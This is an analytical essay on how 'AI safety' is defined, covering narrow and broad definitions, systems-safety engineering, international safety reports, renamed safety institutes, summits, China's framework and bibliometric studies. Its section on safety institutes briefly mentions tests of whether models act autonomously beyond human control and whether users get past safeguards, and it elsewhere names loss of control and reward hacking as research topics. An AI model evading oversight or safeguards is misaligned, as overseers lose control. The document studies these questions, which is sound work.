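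In a draft from January 2025, Fearnley, Habli and colleagues argue for adding psychological harm to the traditional list and leaving out systemic harm, which they assign to the wider subject of ethical AI. They cite social media regulation as a precedent, because Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which chatbots produced content promoting eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject.

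This boundary is hard to maintain. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, with a threshold low enough to include frustration, although a system would be unsafe only if the risk were unacceptable. They observe that people whom AI systems have wrongly accused of debt or denied care have probably suffered psychologically. The same must be true of many people refused a mortgage because of where they live, so much of the discrimination that Fearnley and colleagues exclude could count as psychological harm.

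### Separate names for separate problems

Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law and ethics, as an example of resistance to a wider definition of safety. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Tasioulas complained that the declaration from that year's AI Safety Summit had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and "threats to life and limb" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals.

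In the same comment, Tasioulas hoped that stretching the word "safety" was an admission that the existential-risk framing had been "unduly restrictive". The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration*, a longer version of the argument, objects to the summit's theme partly because "safety" could make regulation look like a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government to solve. It also criticises the declaration for listing privacy beside human rights and fairness beside ethics, as though they were separate. Tasioulas's complaint supports a more precise use of the word, but he wanted governments to deal with the whole range of harms and to involve the public in doing so.

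Yudkowsky wanted separate names for extinction and unfair lending because the problems are different. He also told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to stop that work. He gave no evidence for this in the interview. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long concerned with existential risk, suggested more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. This is good advice for someone drafting a law or a call for grant applications, but a field still needs a name that covers more than one problem.

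Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, would rather drop the term "AI safety". *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025) compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. An aeroplane is different, because a badly built one is likely to crash even with a skilled pilot. Ng thinks "AI safety" wrongly puts AI in the same class as aeroplanes, and that "responsible AI" would direct attention to the people who build and use harmful applications.

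Some AI systems are more like the aeroplane than the laptop, because they can cause harm even when people use them carefully. In the mortgage test, Llama-3.1-8B denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods when given an ordinary lending task, and a careful loan officer who trusted it would have passed on the bias. *Unsafe at any AUC* also objects to the label because nobody speaks of "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine", professions in which rules and oversight make safe practice normal. The paper also describes how organisations push difficult decisions onto operators and users, who take the blame when a system fails. After an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

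Yudkowsky and Ng are both arguing about harms. Yudkowsky separates them by size, keeping extinction apart from everything else. Ng separates them by origin, and accepts that someone should eliminate fake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products. Ng also dislikes much European regulation and thinks the 2023 summit wasted time on "science-fiction" fears, but these are views about policy. Neither argument gives a reason to exclude law as a way of preventing whichever harms remain in the definition.

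Yudkowsky's own proposals rely heavily on law. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that airstrikes might be needed as a last resort against a data centre that broke the ban. A field devoted to preventing extinction by these means would need treaty lawyers and diplomats at least as much as engineers.

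The narrow definitions also disagree with one another about harms. The table applies three of them to the same cases.

| Case | Safety-science baseline | Fearnley and colleagues | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a cyclist | Included | Included | Excluded |
| A chatbot leaves a user anxious and dependent on it | Included only if the injury is severe | Included if the risk is unacceptable | Excluded |
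| A lending model rejects people because of their neighbourhood | Excluded | Excluded, apart from any distress | Excluded |
| An AI system kills everyone | Included, as deaths | Included, as physical harm | Included |

All three leave out the unfair loan itself, but most of what safety engineers do would be of little use in a field based on Yudkowsky's definition.

### Law inside the engineering model

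One influential school of safety engineering includes law in its models, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini assumed that an engineering definition would exclude work such as licensing proposals. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) for accidents that older methods explained badly. Investigators using those methods look for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. Leveson starts from the fact that the way parts interact can cause an accident even when every part works as specified.

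On this view, a system stays safe as long as something enforces limits on its behavior, even as the system and its surroundings change. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's summary of the basic concepts: "constraints, control loops and process models, and levels of control". An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below and receives information from it. In the general version, legislatures at the top pass laws, and regulators turn these into detailed rules, certificates and penalties. Company managers set policies and budgets, and operators and software run the process itself. Test results, complaints and accident reports travel back up.

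The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. Next, the analyst searches the hierarchy for instructions that are missing, wrong or late, and for information that never reaches the people who need it. The best remedy is a redesign that removes the hazard. If that is impossible, the analyst adds a control to bring the system back to a safe state.

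Student lending is an example if the loss to prevent is a discriminatory denial. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Massachusetts attorney general brought a case under it, Earnest's managers set the company's policies, and a model scored the applicants. If tests were missing, as the state alleged, the managers lacked what Leveson would call feedback from the level below. A bank would have a similar gap if its model gave "Other" as the reason for a denial, as Qwen2.5-7B often did in the mortgage test, because neither the applicant nor a regulator could tell what had gone wrong. An engineer using STAMP would treat the wording of the disclosure rule and the design of the model as parts of one problem.

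Leveson intended this breadth from early on. Leveson (2003) applied STAMP-based hazard analysis to the organisational and social parts of a public water system as well as its equipment, and used the results to guide the design. In a January 2026 paper on healthcare, which MIT lists among her work, she writes that many industries use the systems approach and that it has significantly reduced accident rates, particularly in aviation. This is the inventor's own assessment, and aviation has changed in many other ways in that time.

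*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, makes the current version of this argument about AI. Its examples include the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for more than a year. An investigation confined to the software would have missed the weak evidence that Boeing gave regulators.

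The paper also explains why companies' own rules are not enough. Large technology companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay the launch of new features. This works because outages lose the company money and damage its reputation. The paper argues that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, outside pressure, such as regulation, is needed.

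The evidence consists mostly of cases chosen because they ended in disaster. Rushed schedules and suppressed bad news may be just as common in organisations that never had an accident, and these cases can't rule that out. The paper acknowledges that researchers do not yet know whether STAMP works well for AI systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written procedure. It also acknowledges that translating social harms into engineering terms may lose much of what makes them harmful, and that managers may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

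Even if the method works, it supports counting only part of lawmaking as safety work. Leveson's model gives a good reason to include the study and design of regulation, because someone has to find out whether the rules control the hazard. A legislator who votes for those rules is more like a pilot. Pilots are part of the structure that keeps an aircraft safe, but people don't usually classify flying as safety engineering.

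The model also does not specify which harms count, since someone must tell the analyst which losses to prevent. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls for democratic discussion of that choice, and its own list of harms includes lost jobs, lost social services and surveillance. An engineering definition can therefore be as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, both in the harms it covers and in the means of preventing them.

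### The practical case for a boundary

A boundary could still be useful even if no definition is uniquely correct, partly because different problems need different specialist skills. Albergotti argues that no single body has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI. He points out that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and asks readers to imagine it also taking on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

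This is a good argument for dividing the work, as American law already does with a separate commission for discrimination at work. It gives little reason to limit safety to engineering, because the agency that Albergotti holds up as a model of focus writes and enforces regulations. The skills that safety requires have also changed before. Fearnley and colleagues note that safety assessors worked successfully with outside specialists when they began to consider environmental damage, and propose doing the same with mental health professionals.

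A narrower definition also sets clearer standards of success. Fearnley and colleagues argue that physical harms are easier to observe and measure than systemic ones, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. For example, a tester cannot detect the erosion of democracy by examining a model's output. Vague definitions can also cause legal problems. Wang compared the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful models, and concluded that a model could count as safe under either one but not the other.

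But some harms that are easy to measure are not physical. Agarwal and colleagues measured discrimination in lending to a tenth of a percentage point, while researchers cannot run repeated trials of human extinction. If work had to be clearly testable to belong in the field, the lending audit would have a stronger case for inclusion than much of the work that Yudkowsky wants to protect.

General-purpose AI makes even the risk of physical harm harder to measure. Habli explains that engineers estimate risk for a stated purpose and setting, such as reading road signs in fog. Developers of general-purpose models often avoid stating either, and the companies that deploy the models rarely have enough access to the training data to estimate the likelihood of harm themselves. A rule requiring developers to share information might help, but narrowing the list of harms would not solve this problem.

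The last practical argument is that a narrower definition may be less politically divisive. Someone who attended a 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti of a worry that combining content moderation with protection against biological weapons would make all AI safety look like "woke AI". Fearnley and colleagues similarly value focusing regulation on physical harm because they consider it politically neutral. Alondra Nelson replied that the issues in the broader American approach had some support in both parties.

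Physical safety has been less neutral than this suggests. When Ralph Nader attacked the American car industry in 1965, manufacturers and regulators had long dismissed injuries to pedestrians and to passengers who struck the inside of the car. It took a public campaign to make these physical harms count. A worldwide ban on training large models would be even more controversial, however narrow its purpose.

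A narrow definition might still protect some work. Governments that disagree about fairness can often agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, and a team that works only on preventing that gives opponents less to object to. A narrow definition probably would not have protected the name "AI safety," however. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The remark, as Ng quotes it, does not distinguish work on bias from work on catastrophe.

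## How governments and official reports draw the line

Any government that funds an AI safety institute, commissions a report on AI safety or hosts a summit about it has to decide what the term covers. The resulting documents are good evidence of how officials use the term and what work they have given to public bodies. They are much weaker evidence of which definition is best. A minister may choose a word to please an ally, and an international panel may leave out a subject because its members would never agree on it.

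### Three editions of one report

At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominate experts to an advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. All three deal with general-purpose AI, so their scope would include a leading language model that a bank used to score loans, but not a model the bank built only for that task.

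The most direct statement about law is in the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio (2024) begins its chapter on reducing risks by explaining that the chapter's scope "does not include nontechnical (political, legal, or social) interventions", and adds that these are "equally important for addressing risks". Bengio therefore accepts that law can make AI safer, but leaves open whether the study of law belongs to AI safety or only works alongside it.

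Even this technical chapter relies in places on regulators to set the risk limits that engineers' calculations must meet. Bengio describes how nuclear regulators require reactor operators to estimate the chance of an accident and keep it below a set limit, such as one in a million for a release of radioactive material beyond the plant. Bengio considers it an advantage that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable. The chapter also recommends looking at safety cases that have to meet a regulator's limits on risk.

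The interim version took a wide view of harms, covering bias, loss of privacy, copyright infringement and environmental damage as well as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It listed lending among the settings where biased output could do serious damage.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept that list and aimed to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". Its chapter on reducing risks was still titled "Technical approaches to risk management", but the contents had become harder to describe as technical. A table of useful practices included whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that EU law requires for some systems, none of which involves changing a model.

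In the 2026 edition, the corresponding chapter is called "Risk management". Bengio and colleagues write there that risk governance may include "legislation, regulation, national and international standards". They also devote a section to societal resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks from AI and recover. In that section, they discuss tax credits, liability rules and insurance as ways to get companies to invest in protection.

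The 2026 edition also covers fewer harms than the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues limit it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and note that the earlier edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition still covers effects on jobs, and it adds a section on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

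| Edition | Harms | Means | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Wide, including bias and privacy | Technical only | No |
| January 2025 | Wide, including bias and privacy | Mostly technical, with some rules for organisations | No |
| February 2026 | Emerging risks, without bias or privacy as topics | Technical, institutional and societal, including law | No |

In 2024, the report covered biased lending by a language model but not a law against it. By 2026, it covered law as a means of reducing risk but no longer covered bias. A fair-lending statute for AI would therefore have been outside the scope of both editions.

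Bengio and colleagues give practical reasons for these changes, so the changes are little evidence of where the field ends. They wanted to concentrate on the subjects with the most scientific uncertainty and to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists that panel's preliminary report, from July 2026, whose title includes "Opportunities, Risks and Impacts" but does not mention safety. At least in international reports, bias and privacy have moved to the UN panel, a body with a different name.

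The report's refusal to recommend policy is also weak evidence for a technical definition of AI safety, because its reviewers include experts nominated by China, India and the EU, who would struggle to agree on a law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule, but that doesn't make carbon taxes unrelated to climate change.

### What the safety institutes were for

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the three and found that all were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate.

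The institutes mainly did evaluations, testing what a model can do and how it behaves. The tests that the British institute published in May 2024 examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, whether they could act on their own in ways that people might find hard to control, and whether users could get round their safeguards. The Japanese institute planned to do no research and development itself and to draw on other countries' evaluations instead.

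The institutes also worked on standards, which brought them closer to policy. In July 2024 the American institute published voluntary draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, including advice on how developers should set risk thresholds and guard against theft. Araujo and colleagues describe the guidance as close to a policy recommendation.

| Body | Main work in 2024 | Power to regulate |
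|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | No |
| US AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | No |
| EU AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Yes |

Araujo and colleagues also looked at bodies in Canada, France and Singapore, but found too little public information to say how closely they followed the same model.

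The EU AI Office is the most important exception. It enforces rules on AI, but it also has a unit devoted to AI safety and represents the EU at meetings of the safety institutes, where the other institutes treated it as a peer. The EU gave this role to the office as a whole, although someone who limits AI safety to technical work could argue that only the safety unit belonged at those meetings.

The institutes elsewhere lack regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think that they benefited from staying small, hiring specialists and moving quickly, and that powers over companies would have brought bureaucracy and political conflict. These are reasons to give regulation to another agency, not to adopt a technical definition of AI safety. Similarly, a country's food-testing laboratory usually has no power to close restaurants, but both the laboratory and the inspectors who can close them work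 on food safety.

Regulation may also have helped the testers. The institutes had to negotiate with companies for access to models before release. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government strengthened the institutes' position, because a company that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. If so, some of the technical testing depended on the possibility of legal enforcement.

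Critics of the specialised institute model complained mostly about harms. Some told governments that the institutes could neglect fairness and bias, while others worried that they could neglect innovation. The British and American governments both changed their institutes in 2025, but neither did so to take on more work on fairness.

### New names in Britain and America

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

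The government gave two accounts of how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent. His department's press release, DSIT (2025), called the announcement a "reset", and the department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Rishi Sunak had included "social harms like bias and misinformation" in the institute's remit when he set it up as prime minister in 2023.

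Both accounts could be true. None of the four kinds of test the institute described in May 2024 was for bias, although the work on safeguards did look at whether models would produce toxic content. A government could therefore remove bias from the remit without cancelling much of that programme. Some evidence also suggests that the institute continued to work on society as well as models. Bengio and colleagues report that, under its new name, it awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, worth up to £4 million in total, for projects on protecting societal systems.

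The change still mattered to people who had hoped the institute would do more about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had asked in 2023 for a broad definition of safety, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of AI companies, pointed to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and saw the government turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

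"Security" is also an odd name for everything that remained. In their 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues define the security of an AI system as its resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code. Their definition of safety includes misuse, so a model that helps someone make a weapon has failed on safety. Habli would call the same case a security event. The British government in effect agreed with Habli on weapons, but it did not apply his distinction consistently. A written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it is a safety problem by either definition.

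In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look into foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems.

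Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a move away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The announcements support MacKenzie on the type of work, because the centre stayed in government and kept its job of testing models, but they support Carvao on the reasons for that work. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude a good deal, including loss of control over AI, which nobody can demonstrate before it happens, though the announcement does not specify how strictly the centre would apply the word.

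CIO Dive reported Lutnick's explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, its guidance was voluntary, and its staff were mostly technical. Lutnick associated it with regulation anyway, which suggests that, at least in Washington, keeping AI safety technical gave it little protection from political argument.

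Both governments narrowed the harms they covered, for political reasons they stated fairly openly. They were not trying to settle the dispute over means. Both kept testing and research, and neither said whether legal scholarship was safety work. The renamings are therefore good evidence that "safety" had become an inconvenient word by 2025, but they barely help decide whether AI safety includes bias.

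### From a safety summit to an impact summit

The names of the international summits changed in a similar way. Britain called the Bletchley Park meeting the AI Safety Summit. In the declaration they signed there, governments said the main safety risks came from highly capable general-purpose models at the frontier, which people might misuse or lose control of, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which Tasioulas thought stretched the word "safety" too far. Bengio and colleagues cited this distinction between frontier risks and broader impacts when they narrowed their report in 2026.

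At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders adopted a declaration that made safety one of three goals for AI, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen AI developers also signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will test for serious dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. A minority cover other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination, so a few companies include harms like the unfair loan in their safety documents.

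France dropped "safety" from the title when it held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and it listed "safe" among other adjectives, such as open, ethical and trustworthy. Britain and the United States did not sign. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit ended.

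India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes. Safe and trusted AI was one, alongside others such as skills, science, economic development and wider access to computing power. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". This idea of safety is wider than the report's. It covers a country's means of managing AI as well as the harms, because a country without capable regulators and public services is not ready, however well its engineers have tested a model. In his foreword to the same edition, the British minister expressed the hope that AI would bring "security, opportunity and growth". Britain still used the word "safety" in some places, including his own title, Minister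 for AI and Online Safety.

| Summit | Title | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The main subject, with a focus on the frontier |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | One quality among many |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | One of seven themes |

The titles mainly reflect what each host wanted to discuss, and don't necessarily show that governments were losing interest in safety. Araujo and colleagues predicted in 2024 that emphasizing innovation and benefits more might attract more countries, particularly developing ones. A host that wants many countries to attend has good reason to choose a broad theme. The declarations were also voluntary. Governments could sign them without changing any law, or refuse with few consequences, so the declarations are better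 evidence of what governments were willing to say together than of what any of them did.

### A research agenda from Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference where scientists from several countries met to agree on research rather than diplomacy. Its first edition appeared in May. The abstract explains "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" and divides AI safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after people start to use them.

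None of these areas is about law, although the third extends to research on societal resilience, which the safety report would cover at greater length in 2026. The definition of "safe" puts few limits on which harms count. It covers discrimination by a lending model, since such a model is hardly trustworthy, and it includes security, which the British government had made an alternative to safety a few months before. The Consensus does restrict the means of achieving safety, and the second edition, by Casper and Mindermann, makes this explicit by excluding AI policy research. The participants met to set technical priorities, so the Consensus is a reliable guide to which technical problems they thought urgent, but legal scholars meeting under the same title would have produced a different list.

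### Anquan

The British government's change of name from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" would be hard to convey in Chinese, because the most natural translation of both names is the same. The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity, data security and national security. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both meanings.

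Chinese officials and engineers can add another word to make clear whether they mean safety or security, but the shared word still makes documents harder to compare. An English reader who sees "safety" in a translated title may expect a document about accidents and misbehaving models, then find that much of it is about hackers, stolen data and threats to the state.

A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, in Chinese and English. The Chinese word *anquan* appears in both the framework's title and the committee's name, but the English versions use "safety" for the framework and "cybersecurity" for the committee. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

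China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use. The first group includes models that nobody can explain, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and weaknesses in the supply of chips and software. The second includes cyberattacks, crime, help with making weapons, discrimination, and the possibility that AI will one day escape human control. The framework lists loss of control under ethical risks, where few Western safety researchers would look for it. A second version, published in September 2025, gave it more prominence by adding its prevention to the framework's principles.

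The framework covers an equally wide range of measures. One chapter sets out technical measures, such as screening training data and testing systems for weaknesses. Another sets out governance measures, including a proposal that developers register AI systems that exceed a certain level of computing power or are used in certain industries. The governance chapter also includes research on explaining how models work, which most English-language accounts would call technical AI safety. The framework also gives advice to developers, service providers and ordinary users. All four responses to the unfair loan would fit somewhere in it.

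Other Chinese documents and institutions combine the same subjects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a set of safety tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose name lists safety and governance as separate activities of one organisation. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies released voluntary pledges through an industry alliance. Bengio and colleagues discuss these pledges alongside the commitments that developers made in Seoul.

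The Chinese framework therefore comes closer than any other official document to a definition that covers a wide range of both harms and means. Among the dangers of AI-generated content, it lists threats to national security and to "ideological security", which in China includes protecting the Communist Party's political doctrine. This is a concern for supporters of a wide definition, because a definition based on preventing harm depends on who decides what is harmful. A government that regards criticism of itself as a harm can describe censorship as safety work, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has no rule against this.

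## What publication counts and researcher surveys show

Researchers who count AI safety papers have to decide which papers qualify, and that decision largely determines whether research on law is counted. Such counts therefore can't settle what AI safety includes. They are more useful for finding out whether people who study different harms work together, and how much policy research appears at computer science conferences.

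### An early count that included policy

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) divided the field into three parts. Technical AI safety covered the design and monitoring of systems. AI ethics covered moral responsibility and benefit to people. AI policy covered the legal and governance systems that AI would need, including rules above the level of individual countries. A study of any of the four responses to the unfair loan would fit this scheme. A study of repairing the model would fall under technical safety, because Juric and colleagues put fairness there. Later counts usually put fairness under ethics.

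The researchers searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the search terms on Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then used the same terms in all three. This target limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't measure how many relevant ones the search missed.

Juric and colleagues found no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018, followed by two years of strong growth. There were so few policy papers that they saw no point in ranking the journals that published them. They also complained of a severe lack of concrete policy proposals, even in papers that discussed governance.

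The search probably missed much legal work. Only one of its eleven subject areas was policy, and a lawyer who wrote about automated credit decisions in 2010 may never have used the term "AI policy". The technical searches were broader, and common keywords in the results included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, which few people would now associate with AI safety. The ratio of technical papers to policy papers is therefore unreliable. The late rise of policy research is more credible because the search used the same terms for every year, although those terms may have become more fashionable.

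### Who writes papers with whom

Two recent, much larger counts compare only safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether each remaining paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

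They used the same keywords to label these papers. A paper that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", counted as pure ethics. There were 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Another 609 papers matched terms from both lists.

The ethics list includes "AI regulation" and "AI governance". The instructions to Gemini also placed governance under ethics and described AI safety as a set of technical challenges. A paper on licensing dangerous models would therefore usually have counted as ethics, even if its author regarded it as safety research. The study can show how far apart the two groups are, but not where law belongs, because its categories already placed regulation and governance under ethics.

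Roytburg and Miller measured the distance by drawing a network of authors, with a line between any two who had written a paper together. They excluded people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Homophily, the share of lines that join two authors in the same field, was 83.1%. It would have been about half if authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to field.

Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists, so people do not divide neatly into safety and ethics. Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and these figures give exactly 83.1% overall if the network contains only those two groups. The calculation therefore probably left out authors who matched both lists or assigned each to one group.

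Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration seems to arise because some people in AI research in general write papers with a great many others.

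They also measured how many pairs of authors are within five co-authorship steps of each other. This was true of 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so the description of two close-knit camps fits safety better than ethics.

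Because researchers can also learn from people they never write with, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how papers on AI safety and AI ethics treat the other field. It found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field at all. Most of the papers that did refer to it only mentioned it. Among the papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers attacked it directly. Safety papers that did more than mention ethics most often discussed both subjects without connecting them.

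The two studies are good evidence of a separation between people who study different harms, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini hoped to end by bringing them into one field. They are much weaker evidence about engineers and lawyers, because neither reports separate results for legal scholars. Legal scholars may be as separate from computer scientists who work on fairness as from those who work on alignment.

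### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. The study places most research on social bias under ethics. A related model then removed papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side issue.

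Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences were growing quickly, but safety papers also rose as a share of accepted papers, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

The rise in safety research is too large for classification alone to explain, though the definition of safety probably added to it. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on a narrow image classifier as reliability research and attacks on a language model as safety research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, similar work would have started to count as safety research.

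The finding that safety overtook ethics is more fragile, because moving 35 of the 2025 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order. Safety's lead is much larger at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where it had 1,255 papers to 836 for ethics.

Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition, as a comparison with Roytburg and Miller's labels shows. Both studies classified papers from their titles and abstracts, and they had 4,317 papers in common. *Whose Safety?* agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. It moved most of the other papers they had labelled safety to reliability or general machine learning. The two studies disagreed this much about safety without considering whether it includes law.

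The two literatures also describe harm differently. *Whose Safety?* found that 77.8% of ethics abstracts mention harm from AI to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. It did not count references to catastrophic risk or "harmful content", which lowers the safety figure. Still, safety abstracts often describe what a model did wrong without identifying whom it might hurt.

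### What happens when policy papers count

*Whose Safety?* sorted its papers by subject as well as by class, so readers can recalculate the size of AI safety under different definitions. Its safety class has 2,182 papers for the whole period, of which 28 are on technical governance and policy. Another 183 papers on governance and law are in the ethics class. Most of these concern regulation and standards, and others cover subjects such as discrimination law.

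| Which papers count as AI safety | Total papers | Papers on governance, policy or law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety class without its policy papers | 2,154 | 0 | 0% |
| The safety class as published | 2,182 | 28 | 1.3% |
| The safety class plus governance and law papers from ethics | 2,365 | 211 | 8.9% |
| The safety and ethics classes together | 6,408 | 211 | 3.3% |

Adding the 183 papers on governance and law makes the field only 8% larger but raises the share of its papers on those subjects almost sevenfold. Adding every ethics paper nearly triples the field. The share on governance and law then falls, because most ethics papers are about subjects such as fairness and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's harm-reduction definition would give a total close to the one in the last row. At these conferences, the size of AI safety depends far more on which harms a definition includes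 than on which means of reducing them it includes.

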